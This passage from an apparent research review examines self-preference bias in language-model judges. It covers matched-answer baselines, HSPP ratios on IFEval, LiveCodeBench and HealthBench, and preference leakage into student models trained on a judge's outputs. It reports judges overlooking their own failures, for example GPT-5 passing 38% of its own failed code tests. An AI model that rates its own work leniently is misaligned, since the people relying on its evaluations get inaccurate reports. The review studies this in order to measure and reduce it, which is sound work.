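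The medical study by Ansari and colleagues is less vulnerable to guessing, because it compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer. If all eight judges ranked the answers at random, each answer's average rank would be 4.5 whoever was judging, so the average bias would be zero. Random mistakes can still add to the average bias if the models with the best answers are also the best judges, as Chen, Wei and colleagues found for their tasks. A weak model that guesses ranks its own bad answers too high and a strong model's good answers too low, which makes the strong model appear to favor its own answers. This could account for part of the average bias of 1.22 places, but probably not for biases as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94.

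Ansari and colleagues also had the models play a doctor in 200 simulated consultations and rank one another's conversations. The average bias fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The five criteria were nearly the same as before and just as broad, so their vagueness doesn't explain why the bias roughly halved.

### The matched-answer baseline

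To separate bias from uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues use a matched-answer baseline, which is how the judge votes on another model's bad answer to the same question. Suppose GPT-4o solves a maths problem that both Qwen and Llama get wrong. Qwen first compares its own wrong answer with GPT-4o's correct one, and then compares Llama's wrong answer with the same correct one. If Qwen gives its own answer a 45% chance of being better and Llama's answer 38%, its bias on that problem is 7 points. In general:

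bias = average of [P(own losing answer) − P(another model's losing answer)]

Here P is the probability that the judge gives to an answer when comparing it with the winning one, averaged over both orders. If several other models also lost to the same answer, Roytburg and colleagues average over them.

They used this baseline to reproduce four earlier studies, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues. The reproductions covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, meaning that judges voted for another model's bad answers almost as often as for their own.

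The reduction was 99% on MATH500, 83% on translation, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on TruthfulQA. Roytburg and colleagues call MMLU a surprising exception because it has an answer key but still showed clear bias. The average reduction there was about 93%, but seven of the eleven judges kept a statistically significant bias, compared with two of eleven on MATH500. The bias was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (23.3 points) and Qwen2.5 72B (19.3).

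The reduction averages 89.6% but varies widely. A judge that treats its own bad answers more harshly than other models' has a reduction of more than 100%, which raises the average. On MMLU, for instance, Llama 3.2 3B's measured self-preference went from 18.7 to −12.6 points, a reduction of 167%. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 32B's went from 22.3 to 11.9 points, so about half of it remained. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 still showed a significant bias and 21 showed none or a negative one.

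The most negative results came from the news summaries used in the original recognition experiments. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles an average probability of 49%, but gave other models' losing summaries 67%. On XSUM the figures were 47% and 70%, and GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. The judge only had to say which summary it preferred, so if vagueness alone produced self-preference, we would expect a lot of it here. But the other summaries came from much newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in GPT-4's case. They could have been better than GPT-4's summaries even when both lost, in which case the baseline overcorrects.

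Roytburg and colleagues tested their matching by leaving out other models from the judge's own family, which made little difference. They also repeated the analysis for maths, MMLU and code with stricter matches, including a version that used only answers containing the same mistake as the judge's own. If the remaining bias came from judges believing their own mistakes, it should have disappeared in this version, because both answers expressed the same false belief. The bias fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, but barely changed for Qwen2.5 32B (11.6 and 11.8) and rose for Llama 3.3 70B (from 4.4 to 13.5). At least some large models therefore seem to favour something about their own answers besides the conclusion.

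Another version used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. This reduced the three judges' biases to 7.9, 3.9 and 2.1 points, and only the first is clearly different from zero. The original figures may therefore be partly due to less capable models giving worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues consider the different methods' results consistent overall.

They also found that judges were about equally uncertain about their own and other models' losing answers, and they take this as further evidence that the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from which model wrote the answer. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a judge gives both answers a 50% chance. This argument is weaker than the baseline itself, because entropy is the same for a probability of 40% as for 60%. A judge that gave other models' losing answers a 40% chance and its own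 a 60% chance would have equal entropy in both cases and a bias of 20 percentage points.

The baseline also affects how to interpret experiments in which judges reason before they vote. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly reduced harmful votes. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's harmful propensity on maths fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. Better reasoning could cause this reduction just by preventing mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues found less consistent effects on the bias that remained after matching. This bias was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, but on maths it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B. These comparisons are rough because the versions with and without reasoning used different numbers of losing answers.

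### Do open-ended tasks leave more bias?

The smaller reductions on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA suggest that more of the real bias remains on open-ended tasks, as the vagueness hypothesis predicts. But different tasks had different judges, so the averages aren't comparable. The table shows the remaining bias, in percentage points, for the three judges that took part in all six main tasks.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
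|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 9.4 | −4.7 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 10.3 | 0.3 | −5.9 | 1.6 |
| Code | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 3.1 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 11.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 4.9 | 6.8 | 22.9 | 11.5 |

The average bias is higher on all three tasks without an answer key. Llama and Gemma follow this pattern closely, but Qwen averages 8.8 points on the three tasks with an answer key and 6.6 on the three without. Larger models don't fit the pattern well either. Qwen2.5 32B had a bias of 17.1 points on MMLU, 12.4 on maths, 11.9 on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on code.

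The wording of the criteria doesn't explain the pattern. Judges of maths answers had to assess "quality", which is about as vague as AlpacaEval's question of which response is better, but the average bias was 1.0 on maths and 11.5 on AlpacaEval. The TruthfulQA instructions were more specific, telling judges to look for the response that was less misleading and free of fabricated content, factual errors and logical errors, yet the bias was almost as high as on AlpacaEval. If vagueness matters here, it must be because the task itself leaves open what a good answer is, which requests for general advice do much more than maths problems do.

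The reference verdicts are a more serious problem. For the three open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues reused the panel of models from Chen, Wang and colleagues, and they caution that its verdicts aren't a definitive standard. Agreement between pairs of panel members was only 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching cancels out the panel's mistakes if they are equally common for the judge's answers and the other models' answers, but they may not be. Suppose the panel is wrong about 20% of the judge's supposedly losing answers and 10% of the other models'. A perfect judge would vote for its own answers 20% of the time and for the others 10% of the time, and so appear biased by 10 points, nearly as large as the average bias on AlpacaEval or TruthfulQA.

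Losing answers also vary more in quality on open-ended tasks. Two wrong answers to a maths problem are usually both just wrong, but one piece of advice can lose narrowly while another is useless. If the judge's own answers tend to lose narrowly, voting for them more often is reasonable. The judge's standard for good advice may also differ from the panel's. The shared-standard account predicts such a difference, but without an independent standard we can't tell which of the two is unreasonable.

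*Who Judges Matters* used open-ended prompts and included 248 pairs of answers on which two people agreed on a verdict. On these pairs, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 45% higher if the answer came from the judge's own model family, and 47% higher after controlling for the human verdict. Favour on open-ended tasks is therefore not just a product of verdicts from other models, although this evidence concerns a judge's family and not its own answers specifically. The favour also did not appear to be limited to pairs that people found hard to judge. If anything, it was larger on the pairs where the two people agreed than in the whole dataset, where the odds were about 31% higher, but the two sets of pairs differ and the margins of error are wide.

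## The same judges on verifiable and subjective criteria

If vague criteria increase self-preference, a judge should favour its own answers more on criteria about tone or judgement than on criteria a program can check. Pombal and colleagues ran the closest test of this so far. Twelve models from five families wrote answers for three benchmarks, two with verifiable criteria and one with many subjective ones. The same twelve models then judged every answer, one criterion at a time, so differences between the benchmarks can't be due to different judges.

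### The three benchmarks

IFEval contains 541 requests with instructions that a program checks, such as "no commas". The criteria are clear and mostly easy to apply, and the judges agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of verdicts.

Pombal and colleagues used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each criterion is that a program passes a particular test, which is as clear as "no commas" but much harder to judge without running the program.

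HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Many are quite specific. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a bleeding patient in which one criterion is "Mentions fluid resuscitation". In another example, about a headache, a much vaguer criterion calls for "appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas".

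Some HealthBench criteria are faulty. Clinicians adapting the benchmark for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found one that reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." One reviewer thought "The response has no factually incorrect information" was impossible to judge. HealthBench is therefore vaguer on average than the other two benchmarks, but some of its criteria are clear.

### The HSPP ratio

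Pombal and colleagues start with the overestimation rate, which is how often a judge passes an output on a criterion that the reference verdict says it fails:

overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ all failed criteria

If a criterion describes a fault, overlooking the fault counts as a pass. A lenient judge has a high rate whoever wrote the answers, so they divide one rate by another:

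HSPP ratio = rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average rate on unrelated models' outputs

HSPP, or "harmful self-preference propensity", is the rate at which a judge overlooks its own failures divided by the rate at which it overlooks failures by models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means the judge overlooks its own failures twice as often. A separate family ratio has the same denominator, but its numerator is the rate at which the judge overlooks failures by other models in its family.

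For example, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as the judge marked 128 of them (38.0%) as passed. Its average rate for the ten unrelated models was 1.9%, so the ratio of the two rates is about 20.

The ratio can't go far above 1 for lenient judges. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of the IFEval criteria that unrelated models failed, so even if it had passed all of its own failures, its ratio would have been 1.04. The table therefore also shows the difference between the two rates in percentage points.

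| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (+3) | 1.54 (+5) | 1.16 (+8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (+3) | 0.97 (−2) | 1.03 (+1) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (+7) | 1.03 (+1) | 1.10 (+3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (+3) | 1.17 (+11) | 0.80 (−6) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (+9) | 1.34 (+20) | 0.71 (−7) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (+4) | 2.21 (+16) | 0.96 (−2) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (+4) | 1.08 (+2) | 1.06 (+2) |
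| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (+18) | 0.83 (−1) | 1.12 (+1) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (+6) | 5.97 (+17) | 1.00 (0) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (+7) | 20.15 (+36) | 1.54 (+3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (+6) | 1.71 (+16) | 0.90 (−1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (−1) | 1.78 (+13) | 0.93 (0) |

Nine of the twelve judges had a higher ratio on code than on medical criteria. The median ratio was 1.44 on code, 1.07 on IFEval and 1.01 on HealthBench, and the average differences were 11.2, 5.7 and 0.2 points respectively. HealthBench has the vaguest criteria but showed the least self-preference, which is the opposite of what the simple vagueness hypothesis predicts. About half of the judges favoured themselves on HealthBench, and the others were neutral or harsher on themselves.

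Besides vagueness, the benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty and the instructions given to the judge. On HealthBench the judge had to explain each verdict, while on IFEval it gave only the verdict. The ratios could also be misleading in several ways, and Pombal and colleagues checked some of them.

### Could the code ratios be too high?

GPT-5's ratio is sensitive to small changes because it passed so few of the other models' failed tests. If it had passed 4% of them instead of 1.9%, the ratio would have been 9.5. But GPT-5 also passed 38% of its own failed tests, which is a large share regardless of the ratio. The two Claude models passed many more of the other models' failed tests, 22% and 17%, and had ratios of 1.7 to 1.8.

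Small numbers are a bigger problem on IFEval. Pombal and colleagues say in their abstract that judges can be up to 50% more likely to overlook their own failures. That figure is based on GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed seven of them when judging itself. If it had wrongly passed five, the ratio would have been about 1.05. Qwen 3 235B's ratio of 1.30, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.48, is better evidence of bias on simple instructions.

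The intervals for code are probably too narrow. GPT-5's 337 failed tests came from at most 177 programs, and a judge that rates a program as correct will tend to pass it on every test. Pombal and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling individual tests, which treats these linked verdicts as independent.

Another worry is that a strong model's failures may be harder to spot. A weak model might write a program that obviously doesn't work, while GPT-5's might fail only on an unusual input. The data support this worry, since about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs on which the twelve judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

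We can roughly estimate the effect of difficulty from a panel of five judges, one from each family. By majority vote, the panel overlooked GPT-5's failed tests 4.18 times as often as those of unrelated models, although GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. If we take 4.18 as the effect of difficulty, GPT-5's own ratio of 20.15 is 4.8 times what difficulty would explain.

The same rough correction makes some other judges look worse. Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.03, which suggests no bias, but the panel's ratio for Gemma's programs was only 0.41. Gemma's failures were apparently easy to spot, and Gemma overlooked them about as often as it overlooked other models' failures. Dividing Gemma's ratio by the panel's gives 2.5. The same calculation gives 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.9 for Qwen 3 235B.

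Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These figures are imprecise because each comparison involved fewer than 250 tests, but none of the three intervals extends below 3.1. When the team grouped programs by how often the twelve judges assessed them correctly, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in every group with a reliable estimate.

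The ratio of 20 therefore exaggerates GPT-5's bias, but a large bias remains. It may come more from repeated mistakes than from partiality. A model that misunderstands a line of code could write that line and later misread it in the same way, but notice the different mistakes in another model's program. Two programs that fail the same test may fail it for different reasons, so this comparison doesn't rule out repeated mistakes. The strictest version of the matched-answer baseline, which compares answers containing the same error, would be a better test.

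Repeated mistakes would also explain why clear criteria offer so little protection against self-preference, since a judge that knows exactly what to check can still check it incorrectly.

### Could the medical ratios be too low?

HealthBench has no program to produce reference verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models, one from each family, with GPT-oss-120B representing the GPT models. Giving each family a vote could hide bias towards that family. For example, if GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5 miss the same failure, GPT-oss-120B's vote makes the reference verdict more likely to be wrong in the same way.

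Leaving the judge's own family out of the reference raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. The other ten ratios changed by at most 0.02. The original reference understated the GPT models' bias, but by far too little to explain the gap between 1.54 and 20.

Mistakes in the reference are harder to deal with. When Pombal and colleagues compared the largest models' verdicts with physicians' verdicts, the models scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Physicians do little better when compared with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report scores of 0.57 to 0.73 on a similar measure, depending on the theme of the conversation.

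Such mistakes move the ratio towards 1. Suppose a judge passes 20% of its own failing answers and 10% of other models', a ratio of 2. Suppose also that a fifth of the "failures" in the reference are really passes, and that the judge passes 90% of those regardless of who wrote them. Its measured rates become 34% and 26%, and the ratio falls to 1.3. The difference between the rates shrinks less, from 10 points to 8. This is a good reason to give the differences more weight here, and the average difference on HealthBench was close to zero.

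Controlling for answer quality raised some of the medical ratios and lowered others. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with unrelated models that wrote similarly good answers, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 1.16 to 1.35 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.90 to 1.13. Some judges that seemed neutral or self-critical may therefore have favoured themselves slightly, but all of these ratios are well below the highest ones on code.

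### Which medical criteria widen the gap?

HealthBench also allows a comparison within one subject, with the same reference for every criterion. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the two ways it classifies its material. A theme applies to a whole conversation and describes the kind of situation, such as an emergency. An axis applies to a single criterion and identifies what it assesses, such as accuracy or communication quality. Axes should therefore be a better guide than themes to how vague a criterion is. For example, the conversation about the bleeding patient belongs to the emergency theme, but one of its criteria, that the answer tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, leaves little room for interpretation.

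Pombal and colleagues analysed 211,872 verdicts from 400 conversations with a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a judge overlooks a failure. In simplified form:

log-odds of overlooking a failure = judge + conversation + own + criterion type + (own × criterion type)

The first two terms adjust for how lenient each judge is and how difficult each conversation is. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "criterion type" stands for the criterion's theme, axis, length and whether it is negative. The analysis also has a term for answers by models related to the judge. The last term in the formula matters most because it shows whether a type of criterion makes judges more lenient towards their own answers specifically.

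The table converts this term into an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The axes are relative to accuracy.

| Feature | Effect on the self gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.53 | 1.13 to 37.7 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.15 | 1.18 to 3.92 |
| Theme: global health | 2.14 | 1.11 to 4.12 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.51 | 1.12 to 2.04 |
| Theme: context-seeking | 1.29 | 0.90 to 1.84 |
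| Theme: health data | 1.27 | 0.68 to 2.37 |
| Theme: hedging | 1.12 | 0.84 to 1.48 |
| Axis: communication quality | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.13 |
| Axis: completeness | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.05 |
| Axis: context awareness | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.10 |
| Axis: instruction following | 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.12 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Longer criterion | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.01 |

The communication theme covers tailoring an answer to a layperson or a professional. It has the largest estimated effect, but the estimate is too uncertain for its size to mean much. If a judge would otherwise overlook 10% of its own failures, an odds ratio of 6.53 would raise that to 42%, but the interval allows anything from 11% to 81%. The intervals should probably be slightly wider, since Pombal and colleagues warn that their method tends to make them too narrow.

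The theme effects are also hard to interpret because the baseline is a group labelled "untagged", although Ravichandran and colleagues describe every conversation as belonging to one of the seven themes. Pombal and colleagues suggest that emergencies call for more subjective judgement. But the example about the bleeding patient shows that emergency criteria can be precise, so something else about these conversations may explain the effect. Ansari and colleagues found no difference in self-preference between medical specialties beyond chance, with values ranging from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

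The axes offer a better test. Criteria about communication quality produced no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and the interval rules out an increase in the odds of more than about 13%. This is strong evidence against a large effect of vagueness, although the axes are only rough categories. For instance, the accuracy axis also covers whether an answer expresses uncertainty appropriately, which is not clear-cut.

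The result for length is less conclusive. In an earlier analysis, Pombal and colleagues found the highest ratios for the shortest and longest criteria, and suggested that short criteria may give too little detail and long ones may be too complex. The regression tested only for a steady increase or decrease with length, so if both short and long criteria raise self-preference, the two effects could cancel out.

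### Effects on benchmark scores

A HealthBench score is the number of points an answer earns divided by the most it could earn, with negative scores raised to zero. One lenient judgment can change the score a lot. In Ravichandran and colleagues' example, an answer gets 10 points for telling the user to call for help at the start, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a dose, and loses 10 for not directing the user to emergency care. The answer mentioned only fluids, so it earned −3 of a possible 25 points and scored 0. If a judge had counted a vague phrase in the opening as a call for help, the answer would have gained 10 points and avoided the penalty, for a total of 17 points and a score of 0.68.

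Over a whole benchmark, most of these errors average out. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the reference scores and subtracted the judge's average deviation, so that lenient judges wouldn't look biased. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more than expected, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. No other judge gave itself as much as 3 extra points, and five gave themselves less than expected. Only two of the twelve judges therefore shifted their own scores enough that a ranking could change.

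GPT-5's shift is the more convincing of the two. Random mistakes tend to lower the scores of good answers and raise the scores of bad ones. GPT-5 wrote the best answers, so its mistakes should have lowered its own score. Gemma 3 4B's mistakes could have raised its own score, but it gave less than 2 extra points to each of the two Llama models, which wrote worse answers.

But subtracting one average per judge may not remove all ordinary leniency, because a judge's leniency can vary with the type of criterion. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on criteria that groups of physicians agreed on and more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. A judge could give its own answers extra points just because they tend to fail the kinds of criteria on which it is lenient with everyone.

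### Formats, panels and reasoning

Pombal and colleagues also tried different judging formats on IFEval, using the nine judges with publicly available weights. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked one criterion at a time. Giving an answer a single score produced about as much self-preference as checking criteria one at a time, and showing judges all the criteria together produced slightly less.

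Models recognise their own text better when they see it next to another text, and Pombal and colleagues think this may explain why the result for direct comparison differs. The result might also support the vagueness hypothesis. The judges saw the same criteria in every format, but the instructions for direct comparison said only that an answer meeting more criteria "should generally be preferred", which left the judge some discretion.

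When judges checked criteria separately, they rarely turned a losing answer into a winner. In 88% to 98% of the cases where they overrated their own answer, it tied when it should have lost, meaning the judge missed a fault that would have separated the two answers.

Panels helped more on code than on simple instructions. Replacing the individual judge's verdict with the majority verdict of the five-judge panel reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from 20.15 to 4.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but the change was not large enough to rule out chance for any of the five judges.

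A panel can't remove mistakes that its members share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, so the correct verdict was always "fail". Agreement among the five judges was still 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code, where 0 is chance. This agreement must have come from wrongly passing the same failures.

Pombal and colleagues also examined 2,497 possible panels and found that those with more accurate members had higher self-preference. They averaged the members' individual ratios and did not measure the panels' combined verdicts, so the result shows that accurate judges tend to have higher ratios but is not a reason to avoid them. Their ratios may be higher because accurate judges rarely overlook other models' failures, which makes the denominator small.

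More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at the low, medium and high reasoning settings, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71, but it is too imprecise to draw much from. Sonnet's result suggests that the written explanations on HealthBench are not the main reason for the low ratios there.

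### Recognition, familiarity and length

The nine open-weight judges also judged whether they had written each output. On code, their combined ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval.

The code result fits the author-knowledge account, but the causation could also run the other way. Models tend to label good text as their own, so a judge that wrongly rates a program as working might be more likely to identify itself as the author. The HealthBench result counts against the idea that vague criteria let judges favour outputs they recognise, because the judges were no more lenient toward answers they recognised as their own.

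Familiarity doesn't explain all of the self-preference either. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on HealthBench, and 0.94 on IFEval, where the interval includes 1. Judges' own outputs were rarely among the less predictable ones, so the data can't show whether self-preference persists on unfamiliar text.

The effect of answer length varied between benchmarks. On code, the combined ratio of all twelve judges rose from 0.90 for their shortest programs to 5.32 for their longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no clear trend. Longer programs are harder to check, so this is further evidence that difficulty matters more than vagueness, at least on code.

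### How the five predictions fare

**Neither comparison shows the expected wider gap on broad criteria.** The comparison of benchmarks points the other way, and the comparison of axes shows no clear effect. Two smaller checks found no sign that judges favoured their own or related models' outputs. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored medical guidelines by GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 within 0.01 of the scores from Claude and Gemini judges, both on overall quality and on the much narrower task of verifying evidence. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two models graded answers against a detailed rubric, and each scored the other's answers slightly higher than its own. That test is limited because it used only two models and had no vague rubric for comparison.

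Ansari and colleagues conclude from their own results and those of Pombal and colleagues that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because neither study compared clear and vague wordings of the same criterion.

**Disagreement over criteria predicts self-preference less well on HealthBench than on IFEval.** Removing the criteria that judges disagreed on reduced self-preference on IFEval, though probably because those criteria were difficult, not vague. On HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most on context-seeking (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and least on hedging (19.2%). The self gap was clearly wider for emergency referrals but not for context-seeking, despite the greater disagreement there.

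**Criteria written by others should reduce self-preference.** Pombal and colleagues did not test this, since none of the judges wrote the criteria for any of the benchmarks. Their results show that independent criteria aren't enough to prevent bias. GPT-5 did not write the software tests, but when judging its own programs, it still marked as passed more than a third of the tests they had failed.

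**Relatives should benefit.** This prediction has the most support. On HealthBench, the family ratios were close to the judges' own ratios, both above and below 1. GPT-5 had ratios of 1.37 for its family and 1.54 for itself, while Llama 4 Maverick had 0.72 and 0.71. On code, GPT-5's family ratio was 11.9. GPT-oss-120B overlooked GPT-5's failed tests even more readily than its own, with ratios of 8.95 and 5.97, probably in part because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to find.

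Judges don't always inflate the overall scores of related models. GPT-5 scored GPT-oss-120B's medical answers 1.5 points lower than expected, even though it overlooked more of their failures. This is possible because the HSPP ratio counts only undeserved passes, while undeserved fails also affect the overall score.

**Broad negative criteria should behave differently from narrow ones.** The slight increase in self-preference on negative criteria fits the shared-standard account, but it isn't evidence about vagueness without a comparison between broad and narrow faults.

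## Favour towards models trained on the judge's outputs

If judges favour answers that fit their own standard, they should also favour models that have learned to write like them. Checking whether judges favour models from their own family tests this only roughly. A more direct test is to create the similarity by training a new model, called a student, on the judge's answers. Many developers already train models this way because training data from a leading model are cheap, and they often have the same model judge the results.

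### Training the students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges give an unearned advantage to students trained on their outputs, an effect they call preference leakage. They collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained three copies of Mistral 7B, each on one model's answers. They did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used base versions of both so that the students had not already learned from another model how to answer instructions. The three teachers then compared pairs of students on their answers to 500 hard questions from Arena-Hard and 805 more general ones from AlpacaEval 2.0.

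Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to judge i's student, and A(i) the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Then:

leakage score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

For example, when the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini were compared on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

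AlpacaEval has no ties, so both halves of the score are calculated from the same 18.3-point gap between the two judges. The score is close to that gap when the students are evenly matched, but larger when they aren't. If GPT-4o's student had averaged a 20% win rate, the same gap would have produced a score of 28.6%.

The table shows the average score on the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

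| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The advantage can also pass through a second generation. When GPT-4o's and Gemini's Mistral students wrote the training data for fresh copies of Mistral, the scores for the new students were still 19.3% to 22.3%. The advantage is smaller when the judge is another model from the teacher's family. With GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, the score for the original students was 8.9%, and with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it was 2.8%. The older judges may have guessed more often, though, which would also bring the win rates they gave closer together.

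### Quality, mistakes and taste

Differences in quality can't explain these scores, because both judges saw the same answers and a better student should gain with both.

Ordinary mistakes don't explain the gap between the two judges well either. Suppose GPT-4o's student should win a share w of comparisons, and the judges make mistakes at rates e₁ and e₂ regardless of which student wrote which answer. The win rates they give GPT-4o's student then differ by (e₁ − e₂) × (1 − 2w). Human annotators preferred GPT-4o's Mistral student to Gemini's on 53% of 100 AlpacaEval questions. If w is 0.53, a perfect judge and one that flipped a coin would differ by only 3 points, but Li and colleagues found a gap of 18.3 points.

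The score doesn't show which judge is responsible for the gap, but comparing both with a third judge can help. Llama, which taught neither student, gave GPT-4o's student a win rate of 49.5%. GPT-4o gave it 5.6 points more than Llama did, and Gemini gave it 12.7 points less, so most of the gap seems to come from Gemini. Judges don't always favour the students they taught. When Llama's student faced Gemini's, Llama gave its own student 39.5%, less than the 43.1% GPT-4o gave it. Gemini gave it only 22.6%. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that Gemini was the most biased of the three and Llama the least.

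### Does leakage rise with subjectivity?

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is greater on subjective questions and subjective dimensions of quality. If they are right, this would be some of the most direct evidence for the vagueness hypothesis.

GPT-4o sorted the questions by topic. The leakage score was 7.7% for mathematics, 16.5% for business, 17.2% for daily life, 17.3% for science, 21.0% for writing, 31.4% for programming and 23.8% for everything else. The low score for mathematics fits the hypothesis, but it could also arise because one answer is often clearly right, so a bias equally strong in every topic would change few verdicts in mathematics.

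The high score for programming fits this pattern less well. Li and colleagues count programming as subjective because a problem can have several good solutions, but whether a program works is a clearer question than whether advice about daily life is good. The score is more consistent with the results of Pombal and colleagues, whose judges favoured themselves most on code, where the criteria were clear but hard to check.

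For the dimensions, GPT-4o read the judges' explanations of their verdicts and sorted the reasons into categories:

| Dimension | What it covers | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and responsibility | Whether advice is feasible and considers the risks | 32.4% |
| Creativity | New insights or solutions | 30.7% |
| Others | Reasons that fit no other category | 30.4% |
| Logical coherence | Consistency between parts of the answer | 30.2% |
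| Factuality | Accurate information | 29.2% |
| User satisfaction | Whether the answer meets the user's needs | 29.0% |
| Richness | Depth, context and examples | 28.8% |
| Clarity | Whether the answer is easy to understand | 28.6% |
| Completeness | Enough detail, with nothing important missing | 27.9% |

Two subjective dimensions rank first, but logical coherence and factuality, which are among the clearest dimensions, rank above user satisfaction, richness and clarity. Completeness ranks last. Li and colleagues call it objective, although a judge has to decide how much detail is enough.

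The highest and lowest scores also differ by only 4.5 points, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7%, so wording can affect scores more than the choice of dimension does.

These dimensions were also reasons the judges gave, rather than criteria they had to apply. A judge may vote for an answer because of its style and then describe it as more responsible. One explanation could also count towards several dimensions, which would make their scores more similar and might hide a real difference. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence for the vagueness hypothesis and not much stronger evidence against it.

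### Recognition, standards or style

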